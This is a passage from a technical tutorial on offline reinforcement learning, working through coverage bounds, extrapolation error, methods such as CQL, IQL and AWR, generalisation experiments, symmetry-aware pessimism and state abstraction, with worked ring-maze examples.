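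This can happen with an ordinary dataset. If three moves each have a one in four chance of reaching a reward and the dataset contains one attempt at each, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.75³, also about 58%.

The mistake comes from poor data about a policy the agent should not follow, so better data about the left side would not prevent it. The simplest guarantees therefore require all-policy coverage, meaning that C is small for every policy the learner considers. In the ring maze, a dataset split equally among the 28 moves from non-goal cells achieves this, because no occupancy exceeds 1 and so no ratio exceeds 28. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, points out that in the board game Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, the same approach gives a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. If every sequence of moves leads to a different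 state, no dataset covers every policy well. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million sequences, and for any dataset at least one has a coefficient of a million or more.

Single-policy coverage requires C to be small only for the one policy we want to match. This is enough for some pessimistic algorithms, which judge each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. Under Jiang and Xie's conditions, the learned policy falls short of any other policy by at most an amount that depends on that other policy's C. It therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, which may not be the best policy overall. Che gives the example of a driving dataset recorded from people, which covers only what human drivers do.

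### When good coverage is not enough

These bounds also assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Bellman update to any candidate value function gives a function that is also among the candidates. Theory for supervised learning often assumes only realisability, which means that the candidates include the right function. For a long time it was an open question whether realisability and good coverage were enough for offline reinforcement learning.

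*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) studies a setting where the value of every policy is a linear function of d known features and the dataset covers every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Even with this coverage, any algorithm may need on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to evaluate a policy over H steps.

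With eight features and ten steps, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. The dataset contains only the ordinary states. The special state's features are a combination of the ordinary states' features, chosen so that its value is twice the value of taking the first action in an ordinary state. That action leads to the next step's special state, so the doubling repeats at every step, for a total factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

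At the last step, the ordinary states give rewards of +1 or −1. If these average exactly 0, a policy that starts in the first special state has a value of 0. If they average 1/1,024, it has a value of 1. Nothing else in the data differs between the two cases, and telling the two averages apart takes on the order of a million (1,024²) samples. Each additional step quadruples that number.

The special states never occur in the data, so the concentrability coefficient is infinite and the earlier bound does not apply. The result concerns whether covering the features can replace covering the states. Covering the features was enough in the example with distances because the Bellman errors were linear, whereas here only the true values are linear.

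Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that realisability can be insufficient even when C is at most 16 for every policy and there are only two candidate value functions. Their agent makes one choice, at the start, between a safe action and a risky one. Ignoring discounting, the safe action is worth 3/8 per step. The risky action leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states. From there the agent moves to X, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to Y, which gives no reward. The intermediate states outside the group lead to Y or to a third state, Z. No policy can reach these outside states, but they appear in the dataset as often as members of the group do. The dataset has no data on the rewards in Z.

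The learner has to distinguish between two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of X from a state in the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from any other intermediate state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recorded frequency of X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better action | Safe | Risky |

The recorded frequencies are the same in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, the learner has to encounter the same intermediate state more than once, which becomes rare as the number of states S grows. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner needs at least on the order of S^(1/3) samples. For a billion states, that is a constant times 1,000, which would be no obstacle in practice, but for 10³⁰ states it is a constant times 10 billion. The result holds even when the horizon is only three steps.

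The dataset here contains too much, because it includes states that no policy can reach. Che compares such data to records of a cleaning robot on a shelf it could never get onto by itself. A second theorem by Foster and colleagues rules out unreachable states by requiring that policies generate the data. The number of samples must then be at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities: S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 the last is 2¹⁰⁰, but with C = 64 the middle one is only 4, so the theorem implies a serious difficulty only if C is in the hundreds.

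Many practical datasets fall outside both theorems. Foster and colleagues note that realisability and concentrability are sufficient when transitions are deterministic, as they are in the ring maze with a dry floor. Che also reports a positive result from 2024 that uses complete trajectories instead of separate transitions, for linear value functions and all-policy coverage. Trajectories contain no unreachable states, and the learner can use their rewards from several successive steps before it relies on its own estimates.

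Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that a Bellman-complete set of candidates for the best policy's values can also be insufficient when the dataset covers only the best policy.

In the example, the agent first chooses between two actions, u and v, one of which has a slightly higher chance of a reward. The better action leads to state B and the other to state A, each through one of many intermediate states. The dataset contains the right action in B, which is z. In A, one of two other actions, x or y, earns a reward of 1, but the dataset contains only z, so an agent that reaches A has to guess. The coefficient for the best policy is at most 2, and the learner knows that the true value function is one of only four.

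The learner doesn't know whether u or v leads to B. Because the dataset consists of separate transitions, one way to find out is to find the same intermediate state at the end of one transition and the start of another, which is unlikely if there are many intermediate states. Alternatively, the learner can work out which action is rewarded more often. If the reward probabilities differ by 0.01, this takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 samples.

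Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating values and choosing a safe policy are separate difficulties. They bound the loss by the sum of an estimation error and a term for how hard it is to choose a policy that does well under every value function still consistent with the data. The second term is smaller when there is a clear gap between the best action and the second best. The guarantee for pessimistic algorithms in Jiang and Xie's survey avoids this difficulty by making the stronger assumption that the candidate value functions include those of all the policies under consideration, not only the best one.

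### What a sequence of decisions makes worse

Supervised learning also works less well when the test data differ from the training data. A classifier trained mostly on daytime photographs may do badly on photographs taken at night, and we can define the same ratio of frequencies for its inputs. If the ratio is at most 100, reweighting the training examples requires up to about 100 times as much data. But this increase occurs only once. With linear functions and evenly covered features, as in the example of Wang and colleagues, the squared error in the weights of a one-step problem shrinks in proportion to d/n, and the predictions become accurate under any test distribution.

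The first difference is bootstrapping, which a classifier trained on observed labels does not need. If the policy leads to states that the data do not support, errors there enter the targets for earlier states, where they can grow further. Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound in which the mismatches at successive steps multiply. Over 50 steps, a mismatch of 1.1 per step multiplies to about 117, and a mismatch of 2 to about 10¹⁵.

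The shift also depends on which policy the learner chooses, since each policy leads to its own distribution of states. The learner cannot calculate how far that distribution is from the data without knowing the transitions, which are part of what it has to learn.

A learned policy is also harder to evaluate than a classifier. With 10,000 held-out photographs, a fixed classifier's measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. Held-out trajectories provide no such test of a new policy, because they show what happened under the old one. Reweighting them to correct for this brings back the factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The alternative is to estimate another value function, which depends on the same assumptions about coverage and representation.

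### From worst cases to trained networks

As Che explains, a worst-case lower bound means that any algorithm with too few samples fails on some problem. It may still succeed on the problem at hand. The hard examples above need special states with carefully chosen features, or hidden groups that leave all the overall frequencies unchanged. Nobody has shown that datasets from robots or mazes typically have these properties.

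Upper bounds on the error can be far too loose. Suppose the dataset for the ring maze has 10,000 transitions and a coefficient of 73 for the route through a3, and let the logarithm in the bound be 10. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about 100 × √(73 × 10/10,000) = 27, even before multiplying by the constant factor. Every return in the maze lies between −10 and 0, so a bound of 27 guarantees nothing. Yet the dataset contains ten steps east from b3, and a learner that keeps a table of values needs only one of them when the floor is dry.

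The theory can also be too optimistic about a trained network, because its assumptions may not hold. Jiang and Xie recall an old result that fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that repeatedly fits values to bootstrapped targets, can diverge even with infinite data and a function class that contains the correct value function. They add that deep reinforcement learning practitioners commonly see training diverge.

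The effect of network size is especially hard to predict from these results. In supervised learning, adding functions to the class never makes the best available approximation worse. Bellman completeness, however, requires the class to contain the Bellman update of every function in it, including each one we add, so a larger network may violate the assumption more than a smaller one. In the box-carrying experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, larger critics nevertheless generalised better.

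## What learned policies do where the data are poor

Error bounds limit how badly a learner can do, but they don't describe how a trained policy goes wrong. Suppose the dataset for the ring maze with its goal at c3 contains every move except west from a2, which only pushes against a wall. The true value of that move is −3.44, but the network outputs a value for it without any data on it. Networks usually start with outputs near zero, and every true value here is negative, so let the output be −0.5. In their 2019 study of offline learning, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this kind of mistake extrapolation error.

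Because the Q-learning target takes a maximum, it now uses −0.5 as the value of a2 instead of −2.71, and bootstrapping passes the error backwards. Going south from a3 gets a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −1.45, which is higher than the correct −1.90 for going east. North from a1 also gets −1.45, so west from b1 gets −2.31, which is higher than the correct −2.71 for going east. The network was wrong about only one move, but an agent that starts in any of four of the seven cells outside the goal (a1, a2, a3 or b1) will end up in a2, pushing against the wall forever.

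An agent that learns online would try an action it overestimates and then lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't. The offline learner's errors also don't cancel out, because taking the maximum over actions favours estimates that are too high. If a state has ten untried actions, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that at least one is too high is over 99.9%.

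In larger environments, a wrong action can also take the agent to states that the dataset lacks, where its estimates are worse still. If a robot has a 2% chance at each step of leaving the recorded states and cannot return, it will leave them within 50 steps in 64% of attempts.

### Pessimism and weighted imitation

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. It minimises

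½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²] + α E[log Σ_b exp Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)]

where s and a come from the dataset, y is the usual bootstrapped target, and b runs over all actions. The first term is the ordinary Bellman loss. The second is large when some other action has a higher value than the recorded one. In a2, with the other three moves at their true values, west accounts for 84% of the sum of exponentials. A gradient step on the penalty therefore lowers west the most, while it raises the recorded action.

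Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids untried actions altogether. As Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, set it out, the learner trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), and fits V by minimising the expectile loss

E[ |τ − 1(Q(s, a) < V(s))| × (Q(s, a) − V(s))² ]

The indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.9, a recorded action whose value is above V(s) counts nine times as much as one whose value is below it. In the earlier example of ten visits to b3, the two actions that went east have a value of −1 and the eight that went west have a value of −2.71. With τ = 0.5, V(b3) is the average, −2.37. With τ = 0.9 it rises to −1.53, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches −1, the value of the best recorded action.

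IQL learns values but still needs a way to turn them into a policy. A common choice is advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which maximises

E[ exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) × log π(a | s) ]

This is behaviour cloning with larger weights for actions that are better than usual in their state. If β is zero, it is plain cloning.

All these methods depend on how often the dataset contains the good action. The following table compares them in b3, ignoring moves into walls and assuming a tabular learner with accurate targets. If no visit went east, the value of west is −5.22, because the agent then has to take the long way round.

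| Share of visits to b3 that went east | 20% | 2% | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL's value for east (α = 0.1) | −1.30 | −3.00 | falls without limit |
| CQL's value for west (α = 0.1) | −2.64 | −2.67 | −5.22 |
| IQL's V(b3) (τ = 0.9) | −1.53 | −2.44 | −5.22 |
| AWR's probability of going east (β = 3) | 98% | 78% | 0% |

When 2% of visits go east, CQL ranks west above east, although both of its targets are correct. AWR still favours east, but only because β is fairly high. With β = 1, it would go east 10% of the time.

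If no recorded visit went east, AWR copies the bad action. The advantage Q − V compares an action only with the other actions recorded in the same state. When west is the only one, its advantage is zero and its weight is e⁰ = 1, the same as for a perfect move recorded elsewhere. In a region where all the recorded actions are poor, the policy therefore imitates the best of those actions.

For continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, another option is to follow the slope of the value function and add a behaviour-cloning penalty. Park and colleagues use a version called DDPG+BC, which maximises

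E[ Q(s, μ(s)) + λ log π(a | s) ]

where μ(s) is the policy's average action. Suppose the recorded action is 0, the estimated value rises by 1 for each unit of torque, and the policy is a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The average action then moves to 1/λ, which is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.1 for λ = 10. AWR would leave it at 0, because it can only average recorded actions. DDPG+BC can therefore improve on slightly bad actions, as long as the slope remains accurate beyond the data. A good action far from any recorded one is still hard to find, since the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

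The maze also shows why no setting of α, β or λ solves the problem. Moving west from a2 and moving east from b3 may both be missing from the data, but one leads into a wall and the other leads to the goal. A method that judges actions only by whether they appear in the dataset has to treat the two alike.

### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

Researchers had mostly blamed poor offline results on inaccurate value functions. Park and colleagues tested this by distinguishing three possible sources of error: an inaccurate value function, a policy that fails to make use of it, and poor performance by the policy in states that occur only at test time.

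To compare value learning with policy extraction, the experiments used methods that finish learning values before training a policy, so the amount of data could be varied separately for each stage. They combined three ways of learning values with three ways of extracting a policy, in eight simulated environments and 15,488 training runs. The extraction method often mattered more than the value method. The main exception was a large maze with rare rewards, where learning the values was the harder part. Among the extraction methods, DDPG+BC did about as well as AWR or better in 15 of 16 settings. With the same IQL value functions, DDPG+BC scored 191 and AWR scored 99 on a walking task with varied, low-quality data.

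The gap arises partly because AWR depends on recorded actions, and partly because a few transitions can dominate its training when β is high. A transition with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². On the smallest maze dataset, AWR with β = 3 overfitted severely.

Park and colleagues studied unfamiliar states by training IQL agents offline on six tasks and then letting them continue learning online. They measured each policy's error, the distance between its actions and an expert's, in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited. In many tasks, only the error in the visited states fell as the agents improved. That error was also the best predictor of performance.

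This is good evidence that mistakes in unfamiliar states limited the agents' performance. Park and colleagues also suggest that offline methods may already learn close to the best possible policy for states within the dataset, but that is harder to establish from this experiment. The new data came from the states the policy visited, so the error in the dataset's states could have stayed flat because the agents learned little more about them.

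They also found that the value function contained useful information that the policy had not absorbed. At test time, they adjusted each action slightly in the direction that increased Q(s, a), without any further training. This improved on ordinary IQL in many tasks. In those cases the value function must have generalised to the test states better than the policy did, so some of the loss was avoidable without new data. (They also recommend collecting data with wider coverage, even if the actions are worse.)

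### New environments

Park and colleagues tested agents in the environments that had produced their data. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) instead trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested them on 100 new ones. The datasets contained a million transitions, recorded by agents trained online with PPO. Plain behaviour cloning beat CQL, IQL and three other offline methods on the new levels, but did worse than PPO.

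Cloning also outperformed the offline reinforcement learning methods when half the data came from an agent that scored only half as well as the expert, even though bad play in the data should put cloning at a disadvantage. Mediratta and colleagues then repeated the comparison with training and testing on a single level. With the mixed data, the offline methods matched or beat cloning on most games, as earlier studies had found, so the implementations seem to have been sound.

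Another test used WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products, where an agent must find and buy what a written instruction describes. When the methods were trained on human demonstrations, behavioural cloning again did better on new instructions than CQL and one other offline method.

Cloning was also better on the training levels, and with mixed data all the methods lost about the same amount in moving to new ones. The results therefore don't show that value-based methods are especially bad at generalising. Mediratta and colleagues describe the problem as partly underfitting, meaning that the agents had not fully learned even the levels in their data. Park and colleagues suggest that learning within the dataset is nearly solved, which may be true of a single maze or robot but was not true here, where agents trained on 200 game levels at once.

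Later papers treat the two studies as addressing different problems. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) groups Park and colleagues' work with studies of the edge of the data in a single environment, and cites Mediratta and colleagues for the difficulty of transferring to new environments. That difficulty may not be permanent, since *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports that agents trained on episodes imagined by a learned model of the game consistently outperformed offline reinforcement learning methods on unseen levels. However, the test covered only seven Procgen games, with three random seeds each.

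### When the agent has to find out where it is

A policy can be perfect in every training environment and still be the wrong kind of policy for a new one. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. An agent with limited training data cannot be sure how a new environment works, even if it can see the complete state. This uncertainty makes the problem partially observable for the agent.

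Suppose we build many copies of the ring maze, each with walls of a different colour, and block one of the two entrances to the goal in each. The agent can see the colour but not the blockage. During training, it can learn which entrance is blocked for each colour and always take the open route. In a maze with a new colour, it has no information about which entrance is open. If it always goes through a3, it reaches the goal in four steps half the time, and otherwise pushes against the blockage forever.

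A policy with memory can do better by trying the route through a3 and, if the last step fails, turning back and going round the other way. This takes either 4 or 11 steps, an average of 7.5. But nothing in the training mazes rewards turning back, because the best policy there never meets a blockage.

Ghosh and colleagues use a similar example, in which an agent sees a picture and guesses its label until it guesses correctly. The agent can learn to label familiar pictures correctly on the first guess, but if it always gives the label it rates most likely, it may repeat the same mistake on a new picture. A better agent would try its second choice after a wrong guess. Ghosh and colleagues proposed training several policies on different subsets of the training levels and combining them, and reported significantly better results on new Procgen levels.

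Their agents learned online, but the argument is stronger for a fixed dataset of expert play. Experts who know a maze rarely run into its blockages, so the dataset will contain few examples of recovering from one. Pessimism makes this worse by lowering the estimated value of turning back.

### Removing the data for part of a maze

Few experiments vary the coverage of one region while leaving the rest of the dataset unchanged. *RAD* (2026) includes one in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The researchers removed either all the trajectories that entered the bottom-right region or enough of them to leave 20% of the data from that region. They then started the robot in that region.

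RAD searches a set of successful trajectories for states similar to the robot's current one, then follows those trajectories forward to a high-return state, which becomes the target. A network estimates how many steps away the target is. A diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in stages, then generates a path to the target.

The table shows success rates in per cent. DiffuserLite is a similar planner without retrieved targets. The simple version of retrieval adds a recorded state near the robot as a target, but does not search for high returns or estimate the number of steps.

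| Maze | Data kept in the region | RAD | Simple retrieval | DiffuserLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0% | 36.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Medium | 20% | 52.2 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Large | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | 20% | 47.8 | 20.0 | 0 |

CQL also failed in all four conditions. With the full datasets and the usual starting positions, DiffuserLite reached 78% in the medium maze and 72% in the large one, while CQL reached 66% and 21%. Both methods could navigate these mazes, but not from a region that the data barely covered.

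RAD's success with no data from the region depends on its developers' assumption about which states are similar. For navigation tasks, it measures similarity by straight-line distance on the maze floor, so it can look for a recorded state nearby even when the robot is somewhere new. This distance is useful if the way is open but misleading if there is a wall between the two states. The developers also chose to judge a trajectory's success by how many steps it took to reach the goal. They acknowledge that the method does not work when the dataset has no suitable high-return targets.

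The comparison omits a relevant method, DiffStitch, which adds generated trajectories to the dataset to connect recorded ones. In a milder test, where the robot started from positions in another dataset, DiffStitch succeeded 36.7% of the time in the medium maze and RAD 43.3%. So we don't know how much of RAD's advantage in the emptied region requires retrieval at test time.

### Pessimism that respects a symmetry

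Several researchers have argued that pessimism should be as mild as possible, because too much prevents generalisation. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that the structure of the pessimism matters more than the amount. They measure the amount as η, the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic estimate.

Their main example, Rotational Reacher, is a robot arm with two joints. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the centre. Moving the shoulder round the circle and turning the arm with it changes what the agent observes, but the same torques at the joints still work. The optimal values are therefore invariant to rotation. The agent trains with the shoulder at four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested at positions all round the circle.

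In the general setting, the states that an optimal policy visits across all environments come from applying a group of transformations to a basic set of states. The training environments contain only a subgroup of these transformations, such as the four quarter turns. To separate the effect of pessimism from the rest of offline learning, Weltevrede and colleagues train the network to reproduce preset pessimistic values in the states that the optimal policy visits in the training environments. The best action in each of these states must still have the highest value.

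The first theorem concerns pessimistic values that are equal across training states connected by a symmetry. If an infinitely wide network learns these values, and the best action's value exceeds the others by a large enough margin, its policy will with high probability be optimal in the test environments as well. The required margin depends on the network, the data and the true values, but not on η, so the values can be arbitrarily pessimistic.

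According to the second theorem, in some problems one set of values is far less pessimistic than another but generalises worse. Both sets give optimal behaviour in training, but only the more pessimistic, symmetric set does so in the test environments.

The proof uses an agent that starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. The first ends the episode with a reward of 1, and the other two do nothing. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 everywhere. Now suppose the pessimistic values, with η = 1, are as follows:

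| Starting angle | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 90° | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 180° | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 270° | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The first action is best at all four angles. The last two columns, plotted as points, form the corners of a square, and each quarter turn of the agent moves the point a quarter turn round the square's centre. A network that continues this pattern will put the 45° point on the circle through the corners, at about (0.4, 1.11). The third action then appears better than the first, so the agent does nothing forever.

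The asymmetric values in this theorem are mild only compared with the others. The proof requires their η to exceed a certain threshold, because with η = 0.1 the third action would reach only 0.92 at 45°. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a little asymmetric pessimism is dangerous.

Weltevrede and colleagues then tested ordinary networks on Rotational Reacher, where the highest possible return is about 1:

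| Amount of pessimism, η | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric values, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Symmetric values, test positions | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Asymmetric values, training positions | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Asymmetric values, test positions | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The results fit the theory, but the two kinds of values differ in more than symmetry. To make the symmetric values, the researchers subtracted η from the value of every action except the best one, so more pessimism also gave the best action a larger lead. This probably explains why test performance rose with η. The asymmetric values kept a basic lead of only 0.01, so the fairest evidence about asymmetry is the fall from 0.76 to 0.68 within that condition. By η = 10 the agent also failed in training, so the last column is weak evidence about generalisation.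 CQL and similar methods are not given the best action, and may lower its value along with the others.

### Using the symmetry during training

In practice, the dataset determines where an offline learner is pessimistic. If good actions are common in the data on one side of a symmetric environment and rare on the other, the learned values will be asymmetric. Data augmentation can counteract this by adding transformed copies of the recorded observations.

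Weltevrede and colleagues compared two ways of using such copies. The usual way is to train on the enlarged dataset. The alternative is to train on the original data and add a consistency loss, which penalises any difference between the network's outputs for an observation o and its transformed copy o′:

total loss = original loss + c × ‖f(o) − f(o′)‖²

The consistency loss applies whether or not the output is correct. For this experiment, all the recorded data came from a single shoulder position, and the copies were rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. Each dataset had just ten trajectories. The expert ones came from a trained agent, the suboptimal ones from the same agent acting at random 60% of the time, and the mixed dataset contained five of each. The returns at new positions were:

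| Method and dataset | No augmentation | Enlarged dataset | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, suboptimal | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of augmentation helped a lot. The consistency loss had a large advantage for IQL with imperfect data, but for CQL its advantage was clear only with expert data. The researchers tuned the coefficient c but used settings tuned without augmentation for the enlarged dataset, which may have somewhat favoured the consistency loss. They note that the method may be limited to symmetries known in advance, and that they tested it on only one task.

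For IQL, the figures in the table come from augmenting only the policy. Augmenting only the value functions brought no improvement, because the policy is a separate network that still trained on the original observations.

A consistent policy is not necessarily a good one. In the ring maze, reflection across the diagonal from a1 to c3 matches b3 with c2, and east with north. Suppose every recorded visit to b3 went west, away from the goal, and the same number of visits to c2 all went north, into it. AWR gives both moves a weight of 1, because each is the only action recorded in its cell. If a strong consistency loss forces the policy to give matching moves the same probability in the two cells, it will go towards the goal half the time in each. This improves the policy in b3 and worsens it in c2. To prefer the good move in both, the learner would have to compare the values of the two moves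 as if they came from the same state.

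## State abstraction and hierarchy

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state to an abstract state, and the learner treats all states with the same φ(s) as one. In the ring maze, we can merge b3 and c2, the mirror-image cells beside the goal at c3, if we also rename their moves "towards the goal" and "away from it". Suppose again that the agent moved away from the goal on every recorded visit to b3, and towards it on equally many visits to c2. In the merged state, AWR can compare the values of the two moves, −1 for towards and −2.71 for away. With β = 3 it moves towards the goal 99% of the time, compared with only 50% for the consistency loss.

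Merging also improves coverage. When going east from b3 made up only 0.1% of the dataset, the concentrability coefficient was at least 73. But if going north from c2 makes up another 10%, the merged move makes up 10.1%, and its ratio is 0.0729/0.101, or about 0.72. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) explains that, more generally, policies that follow different trajectories through the full state space can follow similar trajectories through a smaller, relevant state space.

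### What an abstraction preserves

Suppose the ring maze has a lamp that stays on or off for a whole episode, and a door between b3 and c3 that opens only when the lamp is on. The maze then has 8 × 2 = 16 states.

Bisimulation, the strictest common rule for merging states, is an MDP homomorphism without renamed actions. Two states can merge only if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. We find the groups by starting with two, the goal and everything else, and splitting a group whenever the same action leads from its members to different groups. In the first round, c2 splits off because going north from there reaches the goal, and b3 with the lamp on splits off because going east from there does too. In the next round, the states that lead to these split off, and the splitting continues round the ring. Eventually even c2 has separate groups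 for lamp on and lamp off, because of a door six moves away that an agent in c2 has no reason to use. Only the two goal states merge, which leaves 15 groups. Without the door, the lamp would never cause a split and there would be 8 groups.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, distinguished five kinds of abstraction by what they preserve. Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the guarantees for each kind in a later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The middle column below applies all five to the maze with the lamp, using γ = 0.9.

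| What merged states must share | Groups | Does Q-learning on the groups find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (bisimulation) | 15 | Yes |
| Q-values under every policy | 15 | Yes |
| Q-values under the best policy | 12 | Yes |
| The best action and its value | 11 | Yes, but the values may never settle |
| The best action | 5 | Not always |

The cell a1 shows the difference between the third and fourth rules. Going east from a1 is worth −3.44 whether the lamp is on or off, and no move is better. Going north is worth −3.44 with the lamp on but −4.69 with it off. The third rule therefore keeps two states for a1, while the fourth merges them. The merged state has only one entry for going north, which can drift as the agent's behaviour changes. Walsh and colleagues note that the values converge if the behaviour policy is fixed, as it is for an offline dataset.

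The last rule can fail because it discards values. Suppose an agent chooses between two rooms, each with a chest, and the best action in both is to open it. The first room's chest holds a reward of 10 and the second's holds a reward of 1, but entering the second room also earns 2. If we merge the rooms, they have the same value, so the agent picks the second room for the extra 2 and earns 3 in total instead of 10.

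State abstraction can save many table entries. In an example by Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves on a grid and can also change a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. Neither helps it reach the goal. Changing the counter always costs 1, but the cost of changing the colour depends on the current colour. With d = 100, a full table has 10,000 entries for every position and action. The third rule ignores the counter, which leaves 100 entries, and the fourth also ignores the colour, which leaves 1. The fifth rule keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy.

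Merging too much can also destroy the Markov property. If we merge b3 with the lamp on and b3 with the lamp off, and the lamp was on during 80% of recorded visits, the data suggest that going east reaches the goal 80% of the time. But going east always works when the lamp is on and never when it is off, so an agent at the locked door will push forever, expecting each push to succeed with probability 0.8. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026) give a similar example with five states in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that such a merger does not determine a single smaller decision process, because each way of weighting the merged states gives a different one.

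### Merging too little and too much

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, requires an abstraction to preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce the time needed for planning or learning. Preserving near-optimal behaviour favours many groups of states, while reducing planning or learning time favours few.

We can see the conflict by estimating the values of the original ring maze from recorded returns. The squared error has roughly two parts. One is the error that remains even with infinite data because merged states have different values, and the other is σ²k/n, where k is the number of groups, n the number of returns and σ² their variance. Suppose random rewards give the returns a variance of 4:

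| Groups | Error with 32 returns | Error with 320 returns |
|---|---|---|
| 8, one for each cell | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5, mirror-image cells merged | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 3, by rough distance to the goal | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 1, all cells merged | 1.23 | 1.12 |

The crude division into three groups does best with 32 returns, although it merges cells with different values, but with 320 returns it does worse than no merging. Merging the mirror images beats the full table with either amount of data because the merged cells have exactly the same value.

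A neural network does not usually sort states into groups. It gives each state a vector of k features and estimates the value as a weighted sum of them. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, describe such representations by their effective dimension,

d_eff = S × maxᵢ ‖P eᵢ‖²

where S is the number of states, eᵢ is the vector with a 1 for state i and 0 elsewhere, and P projects onto the value functions that the features can express. The effective dimension lies between the number of independent features and S. For separate groups, P spreads the 1 evenly over the group that contains state i, so the squared length is one divided by the group's size. The effective dimension is therefore S divided by the size of the smallest group. Four pairs of cells give 8/2 = 4. A group of seven cells and a group of one give 8/1 = 8, because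 the other returns tell us nothing about the cell on its own.

The theorem by Le Lan and colleagues requires at least 8 d_eff log(6k/δ) returns, where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. It then bounds the error by terms like the two in the table, plus others that multiply the error from merging by the effective dimension. A maze of eight cells, with a separate value for each cell and δ = 0.1, requires 395 returns, so the theorem is more useful for comparing representations than for choosing the size of a dataset. It also covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy from complete returns, and its main version assumes that states are drawn uniformly, which is not true of a dataset with a poorly covered region.

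The layout of an environment affects which features work well. Le Lan and colleagues took features from the pattern of random walks on graphs of 400 states and estimated values from 300 sampled returns. The features generalised much better on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges connect, than on an ordinary grid, where the cells at the edges differ from those in the middle. They also prove that a ring, such as the ring maze, has ideal features of this kind, with an effective dimension equal to the number of features.

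On 60 Atari games, agents with a lower effective dimension in their last hidden layer generally scored higher. This is a correlation, so Le Lan and colleagues added a loss intended to reduce the effective dimension and trained an agent on 5% of a recorded dataset for each of 17 games. Its average returns rose significantly. But the loss also kept the features from becoming redundant, a known problem in such networks, so the researchers say the two effects are hard to separate.

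### Learning what to ignore

Many methods train a network to predict rewards and transitions, or to place bisimilar states close together, so that it learns which differences between states matter. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) tested whether an agent can learn this from its ordinary training objective alone. They multiply each input variable by a learned number between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 and is the same in every state. Variables whose number is close to 0 hardly affect the policy or the value estimates.

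The experiments used 12 simulated control tasks with 40 irrelevant variables added to the observations. Half were random noise and half depended on the agent's last action. Ordinary agents did much worse with these distractors. The mask recovered much of the lost performance, bringing agents closer to those that received only the relevant variables. In an easy reaching task, nearly all the mask's values went to 0 or 1, but in a harder swimming task they stayed in between. Training one mask with both the policy's loss and the value function's loss failed almost completely, although either loss was enough by itself.

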